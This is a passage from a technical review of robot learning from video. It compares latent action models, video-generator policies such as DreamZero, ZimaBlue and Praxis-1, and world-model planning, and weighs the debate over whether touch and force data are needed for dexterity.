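$$z_t = Q\big(E(o_t, o_{t+H})\big), \qquad \min\; \lVert o_{t+H} - D(o_t, z_t) \rVert^2$$

Here $o$ is the camera image alone, $H$ is the gap between the frames and $Q$ is the lookup in the codebook. Suppose the codebook has the entries (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and the encoder outputs (0.9, 0.2). The squared distances are 0.05, 1.45 and 3.65, so the change gets code 1. The codebook must be small so that the codes cannot store a whole picture. Four codes from a table of eight, for example, allow only 8⁴ = 4,096 possible descriptions. Since the decoder already has the earlier frame, the codes are most useful when they describe what changed.

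In the third step, a vision-language model learns to predict the code from the earlier frame and the instruction, without seeing the later frame. This is behaviour cloning with $z_t$ in place of the action, and it can run on any amount of video. But the codes have no units, and no motor can execute them. The fourth step therefore replaces the part of the model that outputs codes with a new part that outputs robot actions, then fine-tunes the model on labelled demonstrations, which are the only true action labels LAPA uses.

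The second step is the weak point. The code records whatever helps to rebuild the later picture, which may not be the hand's movement. A camera turning or somebody walking past the window changes more pixels than a finger closing on a cup. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this entanglement in *CLAP*, and say it is why ordinary latent actions need a further stage of training before they can control a robot.

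Their remedy is to reverse the order and first build the codebook from labelled robot movements, with fourteen numbers per time step for a pair of arms, so that every code corresponds to something a robot can do. They then train an encoder to describe the change between two video frames in two streams, one restricted to the robot codebook and the other with its own codebook for everything else, such as shifts in the background. For robot clips the correct action code is known, and a contrastive loss, which pulls matching pairs together and pushes mismatched ones apart, draws the encoder's output towards it. For human clips the correct code is unknown, so a slowly changing copy of the encoder provides the reference. The trained encoder can then label film of people with codes that decode directly into robot movements.

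The human video in CLAP has no action labels, but the method needs action labels from its first step. The robot codebook also limits what the codes can express. Each arm's record holds a position, a rotation and a gripper opening, so a person rolling a pen between their fingers would have to be described as a gripper movement.

In the Toyota study, latent actions helped only when data from the target robot were scarce, which suggests that they are a stopgap until enough of those data are available.

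### Video generators as policies

A latent action compresses the forecast into a few codes. Another approach keeps the full forecast and uses a video generator as the robot's controller. In the simplest version, called imagine-then-execute, the generator predicts a video and an inverse dynamics model converts it into actions.

The humanoid maker 1X does this with its NEO robot. 1X's *From Video to Action* uses action labels to train an inverse dynamics model on 400 hours of robot data. The company claims that the combined system can handle new objects, motions and tasks without large-scale robot pre-training or related teleoperated demonstrations.

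Rhoda AI, a robotics start-up, uses a similar pairing, which it calls a Direct Video-Action Model. *Causal Video Models Are Data-Efficient Robot Policy Learners* describes how it works. The model takes in a long stretch of the robot's recent video and predicts a short period ahead, and a separate inverse dynamics model translates the prediction into commands. This cycle repeats several times a second, and because each prediction starts from real images, errors have less time to build up. According to an episode of the podcast RoboPapers with the same title, Rhoda trained its base model on hundreds of years of web video. A hundred years is 876,000 hours, so the total must be at least a couple of million hours. This stage teaches the model only to predict video. Action labels come later, with the robot data, which can be as little as 20 hours for a new task.

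*OpenWAM*, an open framework from Stanford, separates the two parts most cleanly. Its developers further trained Wan2.2, the video generator that Ma and colleagues also used, on 14,640 hours of video without using action labels or joint readings. They trained the inverse dynamics model separately. In their transfer experiments, they adapted only the video predictor to each new task and reused the inverse dynamics model unchanged, as one would hope from the equation above. About 4,900 of the hours, a third of the total, came from the robot datasets Open X-Embodiment and AgiBot World, whose action labels the developers withheld. The video predictor therefore saw a lot of footage of robot arms at work, which web video would not have provided.

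*Large Video Planner*, from a group at Harvard's Kempner Institute, describes a model that generates a video of a task with no robot in it. Software then extracts movements from the video for a robot to follow. The videos showed the task completed in 59.3% of cases, against 39.3% for the next best video model. These figures measure only the quality of the videos, and generating a good video is easier than getting a robot to grasp an object well. But the group also ran the whole system on real robots, and a robot hand scooped coffee beans and tore off clear tape, two tasks that were not in the training data.

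*World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) introduces DreamZero, which starts from a 14-billion-parameter video generator and learns to produce upcoming frames and actions together, without a separate translator to turn video into actions. The generator's original training needed no action labels, but the joint training needs them. They come from varied robot data that doesn't require many repeats of the same demonstration. The paper reports that DreamZero did more than twice as well as leading VLAs on new tasks and in new places.

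Another laboratory's test was less favourable to DreamZero. ZimaBlue's developers ran DreamZero and π0.5 on the same robot arm, using the official version of each model fine-tuned on the public DROID data. Over twelve unfamiliar tasks, DreamZero averaged 53.6% and π0.5 54.4%. DreamZero was ahead by 5 points when the lighting, background and clutter changed, and behind by almost 4 when they did not. With ten attempts per task, neither gap means much. DreamZero's advantage in its own tests may depend on the training data used there, which was different from DROID.

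### World models used for planning

A video model can also help a robot without producing any actions. If the model can predict the result of an action, the robot can use it to try out many actions and pick the best one.

Meta's V-JEPA 2, from 2025, is the best-known example. Meta first trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video by hiding parts of each clip and having the model predict the features of the missing parts. Because it predicted features instead of pixels, the model didn't have to reproduce details such as the exact pattern of a carpet. Meta then froze the encoder and trained a second network on less than 62 hours of DROID recordings to predict how the features change when a robot arm makes a given movement. Meta described these recordings as unlabelled because nobody had marked which task they showed, but they include the arm's movements, which the second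 network needs for training.

To act, the system receives a picture of the goal and searches for the movements whose predicted result looks most like it:

$$A_t^{*} = \arg\min_{A}\; \lVert P(E(o_t), A) - E(o_{\text{goal}}) \rVert$$

The method draws many random sequences of movements, keeps the best few, draws new ones close to them and repeats. Then the robot executes the first movement, and the search begins again from the new image. Robot arms in two laboratories that contributed no training data picked up and placed objects this way. The method needs no demonstrations of the task, but someone has to supply a picture of the goal, or a series of pictures for a long task.

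*DreamDojo* combines planning with latent actions. It trains a world model on 44,000 hours of egocentric video of people. A world model predicts the result of an action, so the paper assigns each stretch of video a latent action, which is continuous rather than chosen from a codebook. Real commands are used only in post-training, on a small set of data from the target robot. The finished model generates nearly 11 frames a second, fast enough for a person to steer a robot inside it, and the paper also uses it to test policies and to plan. Because the model is a simulator, choosing a robot's actions still requires a search or a separate policy.

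It is unclear how much it matters whether a model predicts features or pixels. On a set of simulated kitchen tasks for a humanoid, Lyu and colleagues found that their model succeeded 55.4% of the time when it predicted features from an existing image model and 20.0% of the time when it predicted compressed pixels. But the pixel version did not start from a large video generator. DreamZero and ZimaBlue do, and they predict compressed pixels with reasonable success, so the generator's earlier training may already have covered most of the learning of visual details, such as what carpets look like.

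### ZimaBlue's 120,000 hours

ZimaBlue is the clearest large test of pre-training on video alone, because its developers varied the amount of video and kept the final stage fixed. They started with Wan2.2, a general video generator. They consider such models a poor starting point for a robot because they learn to make plausible pictures instead of accurate ones, often use later frames to help produce earlier ones, and are trained partly on animation and special effects. The developers therefore trained Wan2.2 further on video of hands and robots at work, and let each prediction use only the past.

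This stage uses the flow-matching loss described earlier, applied to compressed future frames instead of the movements π0 uses. The network's slots for actions and joint readings hold blank placeholders and the action loss is switched off, so the pre-training used no action labels, even for the sources that have them. It did use written instructions where these existed. Like OpenWAM's pre-training, it also included robot footage, some of it from DROID, the robot set-up on which the developers later tested.

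The second stage, mid-training, is the first to use action labels. It trains the model to predict frames and actions together on about 6,000 hours of recordings from four families of robots, adding an action loss to the video loss. The third stage fine-tunes the model on DROID and adds a small, fast network. The large network updates its forecast of the scene at intervals, and the small one combines the latest forecast with the newest camera images to choose movements about 30 times a second.

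The developers tested four versions on twelve tasks that were not in the training data. Eight of the tasks took place in ordinary laboratory conditions, and the other four had glare, flashing lights, unfamiliar tablecloths or extra objects.

| Training before the DROID stage | Ordinary conditions | Changed conditions | All twelve tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond Wan2.2 | 46.7% | 15.0% | 36.1% |
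| 6,000 labelled robot hours | 57.9% | 22.5% | 46.1% |
| The same, plus 60,000 hours of video | 82.9% | 35.0% | 66.9% |
| The same, plus 120,000 hours of video | 87.9% | 57.5% | 77.8% |

The first 60,000 hours of video added almost 21 points, about twice as much as the labelled robot data had. With roughly 120 attempts per version, a gain of that size is well beyond chance. The second 60,000 hours added 11 points, but the evidence for that gain is weaker. Most of the gain came from the changed conditions, where the robot succeeded in 23 of 40 attempts, up from 14.

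Robot data helped most with tasks that involve pushing on something. With it, the arm closed a microwave door in 9 of 10 attempts, up from none. Video helped most with tasks of several steps, in which the robot has to recognize how far it has got. With video, successes at moving two pieces of bread to a plate rose from 4 in 10 attempts to 10. This supports the claim that video teaches how tasks unfold.

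The experiment is weaker support for the thin final layer. Every version that trained on extra video also had the 6,000 labelled hours, so the experiment didn't test 120,000 hours of video with only the small DROID set. Those 6,000 hours are only a twentieth of the video, but they are more than any single public set of robot data contains. Even the first row includes video pre-training, since Wan2.2 had already trained on a great deal of video, so the table measures what video of hands and robots adds to general video.

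The small, fast network also raised the score of the version with the most video from 63.9% to 77.8%. All four versions used the network, so the comparison between them is fair, but this change in how the robot processed its latest images added more to the score than the last 60,000 hours of video did.

RoboCasa365, a simulated benchmark of household tasks in varied kitchens, lets us compare unlabelled video with labelled movement data at a similar scale. ZimaBlue beat the other world-action models on it but came second to Xiaomi-Robotics-1, which trained on 100,000 hours of movement-labelled data from hand-held grippers. The two models differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to the labels alone.

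### Praxis-1

Runway's Praxis-1 is the most prominent product of this view. The company announced it on 30 September 2026 and released its weights for anyone to download on 11 November. *Praxis-1 Is Now Available* (2026) describes a model with 27 billion parameters that predicts video and actions together. Runway says one version adapted to its partners' robots, including a legged humanoid and a six-jointed industrial arm, with light fine-tuning.

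On RoboLab-120, an NVIDIA benchmark, Praxis-1 succeeded in 46.2% of 1,200 attempts. The next best world-action model, FLUX 3 Action, scored 42.9%, and π0.5 scored 28.0%. Only the lead over π0.5 is too large to be chance. Runway also fine-tuned Praxis-1 for the robot Google used for RT-1. In a simulated test, the fine-tuned model succeeded 80.0% of the time, compared with 52.4% for RT-1.

These scores show that a policy built on a video generator can compete with the best VLAs. They don't show that the video was responsible, because the models in the ranking also differ in size, design and robot data. As evidence that the video matters, Runway relies on a single chart in its September announcement. Its engineers pre-trained models on 10, 100 or 1,000 hours of either web video or video of teleoperated robots, then fine-tuned them and measured how far from its target the robot placed an object.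 With 1,000 hours, the average error was 16.1 cm for web video and 16.0 cm for robot video. Runway concludes that web video is as good as robot video for pre-training, and that policies are now limited by how much general video their developers can train on.

박정환 (2026), in *Runway Praxis-1*, a critical summary on the Korean PyTorch forum, estimates from the chart that the error started at about 18.2 cm for web video and 18.6 cm for robot video. A hundredfold increase in web video therefore cut the error by about 2 cm, or 12%. Runway treats differences smaller than an error bar as not significant, and each average has a margin of about 1.1 cm either way, so the improvement is borderline. Two kinds of video that each make little difference will also give similar results. A robot that misses by 16 cm has usually not put the ball in the box, so a success rate would have been more informative.

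The chart also can't show that unlabelled video replaces action labels, because both groups were pre-trained on video and then fine-tuned with labels. The announcement doesn't give the amount of labelled data used in fine-tuning, and neither launch announcement gives the total used for the released model. A network that outputs actions must have trained on some, and Runway's remark that Google's robot was absent from the training data suggests that the data included other robots. It is fair to describe Praxis-1 as starting with video pre-training, but it can't be counted as a case where only a small amount of action-labelled data was needed.

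NVIDIA's results on RoboLab suggest that action labels still matter after training on a great deal of video. The company trained Cosmos 3, a family of general models, on 348 million videos and 8 million action samples. NVIDIA's *Beyond VLAs* reports that a version trained on action data before being fine-tuned for the robot succeeded 36.8% of the time, compared with 28.1% for a version without that earlier action training.

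## The case that pre-training will not supply dexterity

Nearly all the action labels described so far record position, such as where a wrist went or how far a gripper opened. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), Rodney Brooks argues that this is the wrong data. He says human dexterity depends on touch and force, so any amount of film of hands leaves out what a robot most needs to learn. Brooks led a robotics group at MIT, and his companies have made robots from the Roomba to factory arms. His current company sells wheeled warehouse robots, so he has a commercial stake in the argument about humanoids.

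### Two grasps that look the same

A two-fingered gripper holds a glass by friction. If each finger presses with force $N$, and $\mu$ measures how well the fingers grip the surface, the glass of mass $m$ stays up as long as

$$2\mu N \ge mg$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. A glass with some water in it might have a mass of 0.3 kg and weigh about 2.9 newtons. With $\mu = 0.5$, each finger has to press with at least 2.9 newtons, so a press of 3.5 newtons holds the glass and one of 2.5 drops it. If condensation lowers $\mu$ to 0.2, the minimum rises to 7.4 newtons, and both grasps fail.

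Suppose one grasp holds a glass and another, 1 newton weaker per finger, drops it. The glass doesn't visibly bend, so the only visible difference is how far the rubber pads on the fingers compress. If a pad compresses 1 mm for every 10 newtons, the difference is 0.1 mm per finger. *Being-H0.7* (2026) describes a policy that sees only camera images, shrunk to 224 pixels across. If such an image covers 60 cm of table, one pixel is 2.7 mm wide, and this difference is less than a tenth of a pixel. The start of a slide is visible on camera, but a falling glass drops 5 cm in a tenth of a second, which leaves little time to tighten the grip.

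Teleoperation data can record grip force indirectly. To pick up a glass, an operator usually commands the gripper to close to a width narrower than the glass. The gripper can't reach that width, so its motor keeps pressing, and the narrower the commanded width, the harder it presses. A policy that copies the recorded commands therefore also copies the squeeze, although it won't squeeze harder when the next glass is wet. Video of a person doesn't record force this way, because the fingers stop at the surface of the glass however hard they press.

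| Data source | Images | Position | Force | Contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web video | Yes | No | No | Where the camera can see it |
| Egocentric video with estimated hands | Yes | Approximate | No | Where the camera can see it |
| Hand-held grippers | Yes | Precise | Only with added sensors | Only with added sensors |
| Ordinary teleoperation | Yes | Exact | A trace, in the commands | Rarely |
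| People wearing pressure gloves | Yes | Tracked hands | Pressure on fingers and palm | Yes |
| Robots with touch sensors | Yes | Exact | At the sensors | Yes |
| Physics simulation | Rendered | Exact | Exact for simulated physics | Exact for simulated physics |

Many jobs don't need the last two columns. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who designed the household challenges that Physical Intelligence's robots later attempted. Holson's list of what teleoperation lacked in 2025 includes force feedback at the wrist, fine control of the fingers, a sense of touch, and precision better than about 1 to 3 cm. Folding a towel needs none of these, because a pinch is enough and the camera shows whether it has worked. *Tactile-WAM* (2026) lists tasks at the other extreme, including insertion, assembly and reorienting an object, which often depend on slipping, jamming or small misalignments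 that a camera barely shows.

### What Brooks takes from human hands

Brooks cites two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, with her fingertips numbed, she fumbles, fails to pick up a match lying on the table, and takes four times as long. She could still feel the rest of her hand and the effort in her muscles, so she had far more sensory feedback than a robot with only cameras.

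This evidence comes from one person doing one task, and she did light the match. She had also lost a sense she had relied on all her life, whereas a robot that never had touch could learn slower strategies that don't need it. But humanoid makers expect their robots to replace human workers, and one that takes four times as long would be hard to sell.

Brooks also argues that the successes of learning from huge data sets in speech, images and text all started from a signal that people already knew how to record. Telephone engineers had worked out which parts of a sound listeners need in order to understand speech, cameras had long stored pictures for human eyes, and writing had stored language. Nobody has a comparable tradition of storing and replaying touch. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors of several kinds, some of which respond to the faint vibrations of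 an object beginning to slip. Collecting more data won't help engineers if they don't know which of these signals matter.

He also doubts the usual form of a policy, which turns each sensation directly into a movement. He says people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it.

### Goldberg's remedy

Goldberg's main worry is the quantity of robot data. He wants companies to produce more of it by first building useful robots with what he calls good old-fashioned engineering, adding learned parts where they help. An engineered robot divides the job into modules. One might locate a parcel, another plan a path to it, and a third calculate the joint angles needed to follow the path. Engineers can test, repair or replace each module separately, which makes it easier to reach the reliability that customers pay for.

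The working robots then record data that improve them and help them learn related jobs. Waymo's taxis learned highway merging this way, and Ambi's parcel sorters learned stacking. Ambi's machines still drop a package a few times an hour, and a person steps in. Goldberg accepts that end-to-end learning will eventually overtake engineering, but argues that engineering will produce useful robots, and their data, sooner.

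The roboticist Chris Paxton disputes the value of data from deployed robots. He argues that these robots rarely meet enough novelty to matter and that constrained industrial jobs teach little that transfers, according to topicqueue's *5,000 Hours of Touch, and Four Ways to Get It* (2026). Ambi's move from sorting parcels to stacking them is some evidence against him, but the two tasks are similar.

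Goldberg's plan also does little to supply the signals that Brooks says are missing. Working robots record force only if they have force sensors. Brooks notes that industry still relies on two-fingered grippers and suction cups because no one has made jointed fingers that are strong and durable enough. The robots that companies can deploy soonest will therefore produce plenty of data about picking up parcels but very little about finer tasks such as lighting a match.

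### Fine work with cameras alone

Robot policies without touch sensing have inserted a key, spread peanut butter and unscrewed bottle caps. These results show that the tasks don't require a touch sensor, but not that force is unimportant. Peanut butter can be spread with a wide range of pressures. An arm that gives slightly can let a key slide into its slot without measuring force. If the lock and key are always the same, the policy can copy a typical push from its demonstrations.

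Comparisons with and without touch are more informative, and two from 2026 test policies on tasks that their developers chose because contact matters. *T-Rex* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested robots with two five-fingered hands on 12 such tasks, 16 times each, with partial credit for unfinished attempts. *SimpleTouch* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) added touch to π0.5 and compared the result with the ordinary π0.5 after training both on the same 50 demonstrations per task.

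| Task | Study | Without touch | With touch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a bottle (simulated) | Yang and colleagues | 92% | 100% |
| Insert an object into a hole (simulated) | Yang and colleagues | 26% | 85% |
| Pull out a key (simulated) | Yang and colleagues | 36% | 62% |
| Wipe a board | Yang and colleagues | 45% | 85% |
| Insert a USB plug | Yang and colleagues | 10% | 30% |
| Transfer an egg | Niu and colleagues | 44% | 75% |
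| Open a lock | Niu and colleagues | 19% | 47% |
| Screw in a light bulb | Niu and colleagues | 18% | 35% |

Touch raised scores by 8 points for lifting a bottle and by 59 for inserting an object into a hole, as Brooks would predict. Even with touch, the robots inserted a USB plug in only 6 of 20 attempts, which also fits his view. Current sensors, or current ways of using them, are therefore still far from matching a human fingertip.

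Other results from the same experiments count against the stronger claim that video of human hands is the wrong data. The 12 tasks were chosen because they depend on force, yet two small policies that had touch but no large-scale pre-training averaged 3% and 6%, while a policy pre-trained on human video with the EgoScale recipe, without touch, averaged 35%. T-Rex, which had both, averaged 65%. The 30-point gap between the last two overstates the value of touch, because T-Rex also trained on 100 hours of varied robot recordings that the EgoScale policy didn't get. Yang and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by removing touch from their own design, which lowered the average over four simulated tasks from 74.3% to 39.0%.

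In both studies, the policy's large-scale pre-training included no touch data. T-Rex learned first from 22,889 hours of human video, then from 100 hours of robot data that included touch. Niu and colleagues, including Goldberg, built the robot dataset around 22 basic movements and more than 200 objects. SimpleTouch used only 50 demonstrations per task, although it relied on a separate network already trained to interpret touch sensors. A modest amount of touch data, added after pre-training, may therefore be enough for a policy to use what it learned from video.

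How developers add touch data matters a great deal. When Niu and colleagues simply fed force readings to π0.5, its average score fell from 17% to 6%. *Tactile-WAM* describes a similar problem in world-action models, where a small amount of touch data disrupts what the model learned from video. T-Rex handles images and touch in separate networks, which split the ten rounds of flow matching. A slow network processes the images and does the first six rounds once for each chunk of 16 actions. A small, fast network then does the last four with the newest touch readings, and repeats them after every fourth action. The robot can therefore adjust its grip several times before it next looks at the whole scene, which is close to Brooks's idea of a plan that touch adjusts.

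SimpleTouch also weakens his point about recording. Its sensors use a camera to film a soft pad as it deforms against an object, so they record touch as images. When Yang and colleagues replaced the specialized network for processing these images with one designed for ordinary images, the average over the four simulated tasks fell only from 74.3% to 67.8%. On inserting a tube it fell from 100% to 73%, so the specialized network still mattered for the hardest contact.

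### Pre-training on touch

Developers have also begun to include touch data in pre-training. NeoteAI and Fudan University have released OpenNeoData, more than 5,000 hours of robot recordings with two touch cameras on every gripper, and *N_0-VTLA* (2026) presents a policy pre-trained on the same laboratories' touch data. Others record people wearing pressure gloves. *TouchScale* (2026) offers 500 hours of such recordings. *DexTouch-WM* (2026) describes about 100 hours covering 50 everyday tasks, and its developers fitted the same glove to a robot hand so that human and robot readings would match. *TouchWorld* (2026) reports a model trained first on people's palm pressure and then on 10 hours of robot demonstrations. These collections are tiny compared with a million hours of video, and someone must wear or operate special hardware to record every hour.

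The cheap alternative is to estimate touch from ordinary video. Being-H0.8, the successor to Being-H0.7, uses contact estimates for more than 500,000 hours of human video, along with measured pressure where available. *TactoHand* (Xi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail the model that produces these estimates. The physics of the glass shows what such a model can and cannot recover.

Newton's second law gives the total force that hands and any supporting surface exert on an object from its motion:

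$$F = m(a - g)$$

Here $a$ is the object's acceleration and $g$ points downwards. For a glass held still, $a$ is zero and the total force is 2.9 newtons upwards. The two fingers squeeze in opposite directions, so those forces cancel and the total is the same whether each finger presses with 3 newtons or 30. Xi and colleagues acknowledge that motion doesn't determine how the force is spread over the hand, so they label each point on the skin by choosing a pattern of small, smoothly changing forces that explains the motion. A firm squeeze and a barely sufficient one therefore get much the same label. They also treat every rigid object as if it weighed 1 kg, which would more than triple the estimated weight of the glass.

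Being-H0.8 avoids some of this because, as topicqueue describes it, the half-million hours include estimates of contact and of the distance between skin and object, but not of force. A policy can learn from these where and when a hand touches something, but not how hard. Contact is also difficult to estimate. On a data set held out of training, Xi and colleagues' model scored 50.5 on a 100-point accuracy measure, against 18.0 for an earlier method.

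Models trained on glove recordings can do better on force, because they learn how hard people usually press in scenes that look a certain way. *EgoTac* (2026) introduces a model that estimates force and contact over both hands, and *Ego2Contact* (2026) describes one that supplies estimated touch to robot policies. If people hold a full jug more firmly than an empty one, such a model can estimate the force well when the video shows that the jug is full. But it estimates only the usual force, so it can't distinguish two grasps that look the same but use different force. The estimate is probably most useful as a starting point, which a robot with touch sensors could correct once it has hold of the jug.

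In July 2026, only OpenNeoData was available to download, so nobody outside BeingBeyond, the company that makes Being-H0.8, could check whether its estimated half a million hours of data were more useful than OpenNeoData's 5,000 measured hours.

### Results that would decide it

The sceptics would be wrong about touch if a robot with only cameras matched an otherwise identical robot with touch sensors on tasks where the required force changes without any visible sign. For example, a glass could be dry or wet, or an opaque bottle could be full or empty. Both robots would need enough attempts to rule out chance, and a time limit close to what a person takes.

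A trend across different amounts of video would be almost as informative. Developers could pre-train both versions on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 hours of video, giving the touch version the same small set of touch recordings each time. If the gap between them closed as the amount of video increased, video of hands would be teaching force control. If both improved at folding towels but the camera-only robot made no progress at handling wet glasses, the sceptics would have strong support.

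One test of Goldberg's proposal would compare a robot that had spent years on a paying job with one pre-trained on the same number of hours from varied homes and shops. If the first robot learned a new job from fewer demonstrations, Goldberg's case would be stronger. If the second learned faster, Paxton would be right that working robots see too little that is new. In September 2025, Brooks predicted that the first profitable deployment of humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away.

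## Does predicting video teach a robot to act?

Brooks's objection is about signals that cameras miss, such as touch. Even if touch didn't matter, a learner watching video without action labels would still have to work out which changes in the scene the person caused, and with what movement.

### What a change in the picture leaves open

Suppose a woman wears a head-mounted camera whose pictures are 224 pixels wide and cover 90 degrees. If she turns her head 5 degrees to the right and keeps her hands still, objects near the middle of the picture shift about 10 pixels to the left. If she keeps her head still and moves a hand 4.4 cm to the left at a distance of half a metre from the lens, the hand shifts left by about the same amount in the picture. A robot copying her should do nothing in the first case and move its arm in the second.

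A careful viewer can distinguish a head turn from a hand movement, because the table shifts in the frame only when the head turns. But a latent action model is trained only to rebuild the later frame. The head turn changes nearly all of the 50,176 pixels, while the hand covers about 800, so the model can reduce most of its error by encoding the head turn. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, reports that experiments with distracting motion confirm this problem.

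Movement towards or away from the camera can be barely visible. In the same picture, a hand 9 cm wide is 20.2 pixels across at half a metre. Moving it 2 cm straight away from the camera shrinks it to 19.4 pixels, whereas moving it 2 cm sideways shifts it by 4.5 pixels. In *Multi-View Latent Action Pretraining for Cross-Embodiment Robot Learning from Videos*, Hausdörfer, Minzenmay and colleagues (2026) measured how well a small network could recover a robot's true movements from latent actions. Latent actions learned from two synchronized cameras did 17% better than those learned from one. Even a hundred times more single-camera video did not fully recover movement towards or away from the camera. Most web video comes from one camera, so every such clip has the same ambiguity and adding more clips can't remove it.

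### What theorists have proved

Misra, Saran and colleagues (2024) made part of this argument precise in *Towards Principled Representation Learning from Videos for Reinforcement Learning*. They study an agent that learns from video to identify the hidden state of its world, then uses this to learn tasks. They analyse two common methods for the video stage: forward modelling, which predicts later frames, and temporal contrastive learning, which compares frames according to how they follow one another in time. They prove that a bounded amount of video is enough for both methods if irrelevant changes are independent from one frame to the next, like grain in a dim picture. But when those changes persist over time, like people or cars moving in the background, they prove that learning from video can take exponentially more samples than learning from recordings with action labels.

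A model trained to predict the next frame has no reason to store video grain, because grain is unpredictable. A car crossing the window is predictable, so the model lowers its error by tracking the car as carefully as the cup. With action labels, a model can learn that the car is irrelevant, because it keeps driving whatever the robot does. The theorem is a worst-case result. It shows that some settings are this hard, but an ordinary kitchen may be much easier.

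Zhang, Pearce and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?*, analyse a linear version of a latent action model. They connect it to principal component analysis, a standard method that summarizes data by its directions of greatest variation. A toy case shows why that matters. Let the change between two frames have two independent parts, one from the hand with variance 1 and one from the head with variance 9, and let the code hold a single number. Storing the head's part leaves an error of 1, while storing the hand's part leaves an error of 9, so training chooses the head. Now add a penalty for failing to predict the hand's recorded movement:

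$$L = \text{reconstruction error} + \lambda \times \text{action error}$$

The loss is $1 + \lambda$ for the head code and 9 for the hand code, so the hand code has the lower loss once the weight $\lambda$ exceeds 8. Removing clips with a lot of head movement also favours the hand code, because it lowers that code's loss. Zhang and colleagues justify both remedies theoretically, but only for linear models.

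### How many labels a code needs

In *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies*, Lachapelle (2025) asks whether latent actions are identifiable, meaning that unlimited data of a given kind would determine them. Latent actions still require a small labelled set to train the final layer that outputs real actions.

The number of labelled steps needed depends on the codes. If there are eight equally common codes and each matches a single action, it takes about 22 randomly chosen labelled steps, on average, to see every code at least once. But if one code covers both "turned her head" and "reached left", training only the final layer on labels can't separate the two. The developers would also have to retrain the layers beneath it, or use some labels earlier, while the model is still learning its codes. The survey of video research reports that when scenes contain distracting motion, a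 limited number of action labels can substantially improve what the codes capture.

Differences between people can do some of the same work without labels. *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity* (2026) asks when pairs of frames are enough, provided the learner also knows who made each recording. In simple notation,

$$p(o_{t+1} \mid o_t, e) = \sum_z \pi(z \mid o_t, e)\; p(o_{t+1} \mid o_t, z)$$

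where $e$ is the demonstrator and $z$ the unseen action. People choose actions with different frequencies, but the same action has the same effect whoever takes it. Suppose one person moves the cup left in 80% of clips and another in 20%, while the curtain flutters in half of everyone's clips. Only the cup's movement varies with the person, so it must reflect a choice.

This would be hard to apply to web video, where each person also has a different kitchen, so the method could mistake differences between rooms for differences between choices. Even in ideal conditions, it recovers actions without identifying which is which, so connecting them to motors still takes a few labels. And because the camera wearer also controls her head, a method that perfectly recovered her actions would include head turns, which a robot arm doesn't need.

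### Taking away the hand labels

We can learn little from these results about how much harm missing labels do in practice. Ma and colleagues measured this by pre-training models on the same 1,000 hours of human video and changing only how much of it had hand-motion targets (none, about half or all). Every model could learn to predict the video. They then fine-tuned every model on the same 50 labelled demonstrations per RoboTwin task.

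| Test condition, after 20,000 pre-training steps | Video only | Hand motion for about half the video |
|---|---|---|
| Same scene as the demonstrations | 70.4% | 75.2% |
| New backgrounds and table textures | 13.0% | 34.8% |
| Everything randomized | 3.6% | 16.3% |

Each model made 2,500 attempts per condition, so chance can't explain the gaps. From 10,000 to 30,000 training steps, the video-only model stayed near 13% with new backgrounds and 3% with everything randomized. Over the same steps, the half-labelled model rose from 30.0% to 40.4% with new backgrounds and from 12.3% to 20.1% with everything randomized. In familiar scenes, the video-only model barely beat a model trained without human video, which scored 69.5%.

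In their main scaling runs, a model pre-trained on only 500 hours, all hand-labelled, scored 37.9% with new backgrounds. The half-labelled model, with about 500 labelled hours and 500 unlabelled ones, reached 40.4%. The unlabelled half therefore seems to have added only two or three points, and some of that could come from the wider range of tasks in the larger collection. With labels on all 1,000 hours, the score was 48.2%.

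The experiment may understate the value of video for two reasons. Before fine-tuning, the action part of the network was trained only on hand labels, so in the video-only model it started from scratch. The default version of the model also chooses actions from the current frame alone, so what it learned about forecasting could affect the robot's actions only through the features it computes from that frame. As in ZimaBlue's test, the comparison doesn't measure the effect of what Wan2.2 had already learned from general video.

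### Codes and captions at Toyota

In the Toyota study, Lin and colleagues also extracted latent actions from the unlabelled human video and the robot recordings, and trained their vision-language model to predict them. Training on the latent actions and the real robot actions together gave no improvement. Training on the latent actions first and the robot actions second improved performance on new tasks, but this might have been because the policy also received more training.

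One experiment compared two policies, both trained on all the robot data and then on only the data from Toyota's own robots. One policy had first been trained on latent actions from all the video, and it did no better. In tests with different amounts of robot data, from a single task up to the whole set, training on latent actions helped when data were scarce and helped less as the amount grew.

Hausdörfer and colleagues also found a benefit when labelled demonstrations were scarce. Their policy succeeded 42.7% of the time with few demonstrations and 75.1% with the full set. Adding latent actions from single-camera video of other robots raised the lower figure by 6.2 points. Latent actions from two-camera video raised it by 13.5 points, about two-fifths of the gap. The videos showed the same simulated tasks, which makes this an easier test than web video would be.

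Another of Lin and colleagues' tests makes it less likely that Toyota's negative result came from codes full of camera movement. They compressed the robots' own recorded actions into short codes, eight tokens from a table of 32 for each chunk, and pre-trained on those. These codes contain no head turns, and they didn't help in the data-rich comparison either. Short codes may add little when a policy already learns from thousands of real movements.

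The written descriptions of the same human videos did help. When Lin and colleagues trained policies to produce them, the policies handled changed conditions, new tasks and unfamiliar instructions better. Continuing this training in the second phase helped most with objects missing from the robot data. The descriptions made no significant difference on familiar tasks.

A sentence like "the right hand lifts the lid" leaves out the head turn because the model that wrote it had learned from people's captions which events count as actions. The descriptions are therefore a kind of label, though they don't give distances or angles. They improved the same abilities as ordinary vision-language data, so they probably taught meaning more than movement. The study didn't include video prediction or hand poses, so it doesn't show whether those would have taught more.

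### Taking away the video

Dyna Robotics says video prediction drives its transfer from people to robots. According to the summary that gmagazine reprints, Dyna kept 50,000 hours of human video with action labels and added video that the model only had to predict.

| Video-only hours added | Error on actions of unseen robots |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.340 |
| 1,000 | 0.245 |
| 10,000 | 0.170 |
| 50,000 | 0.120 |

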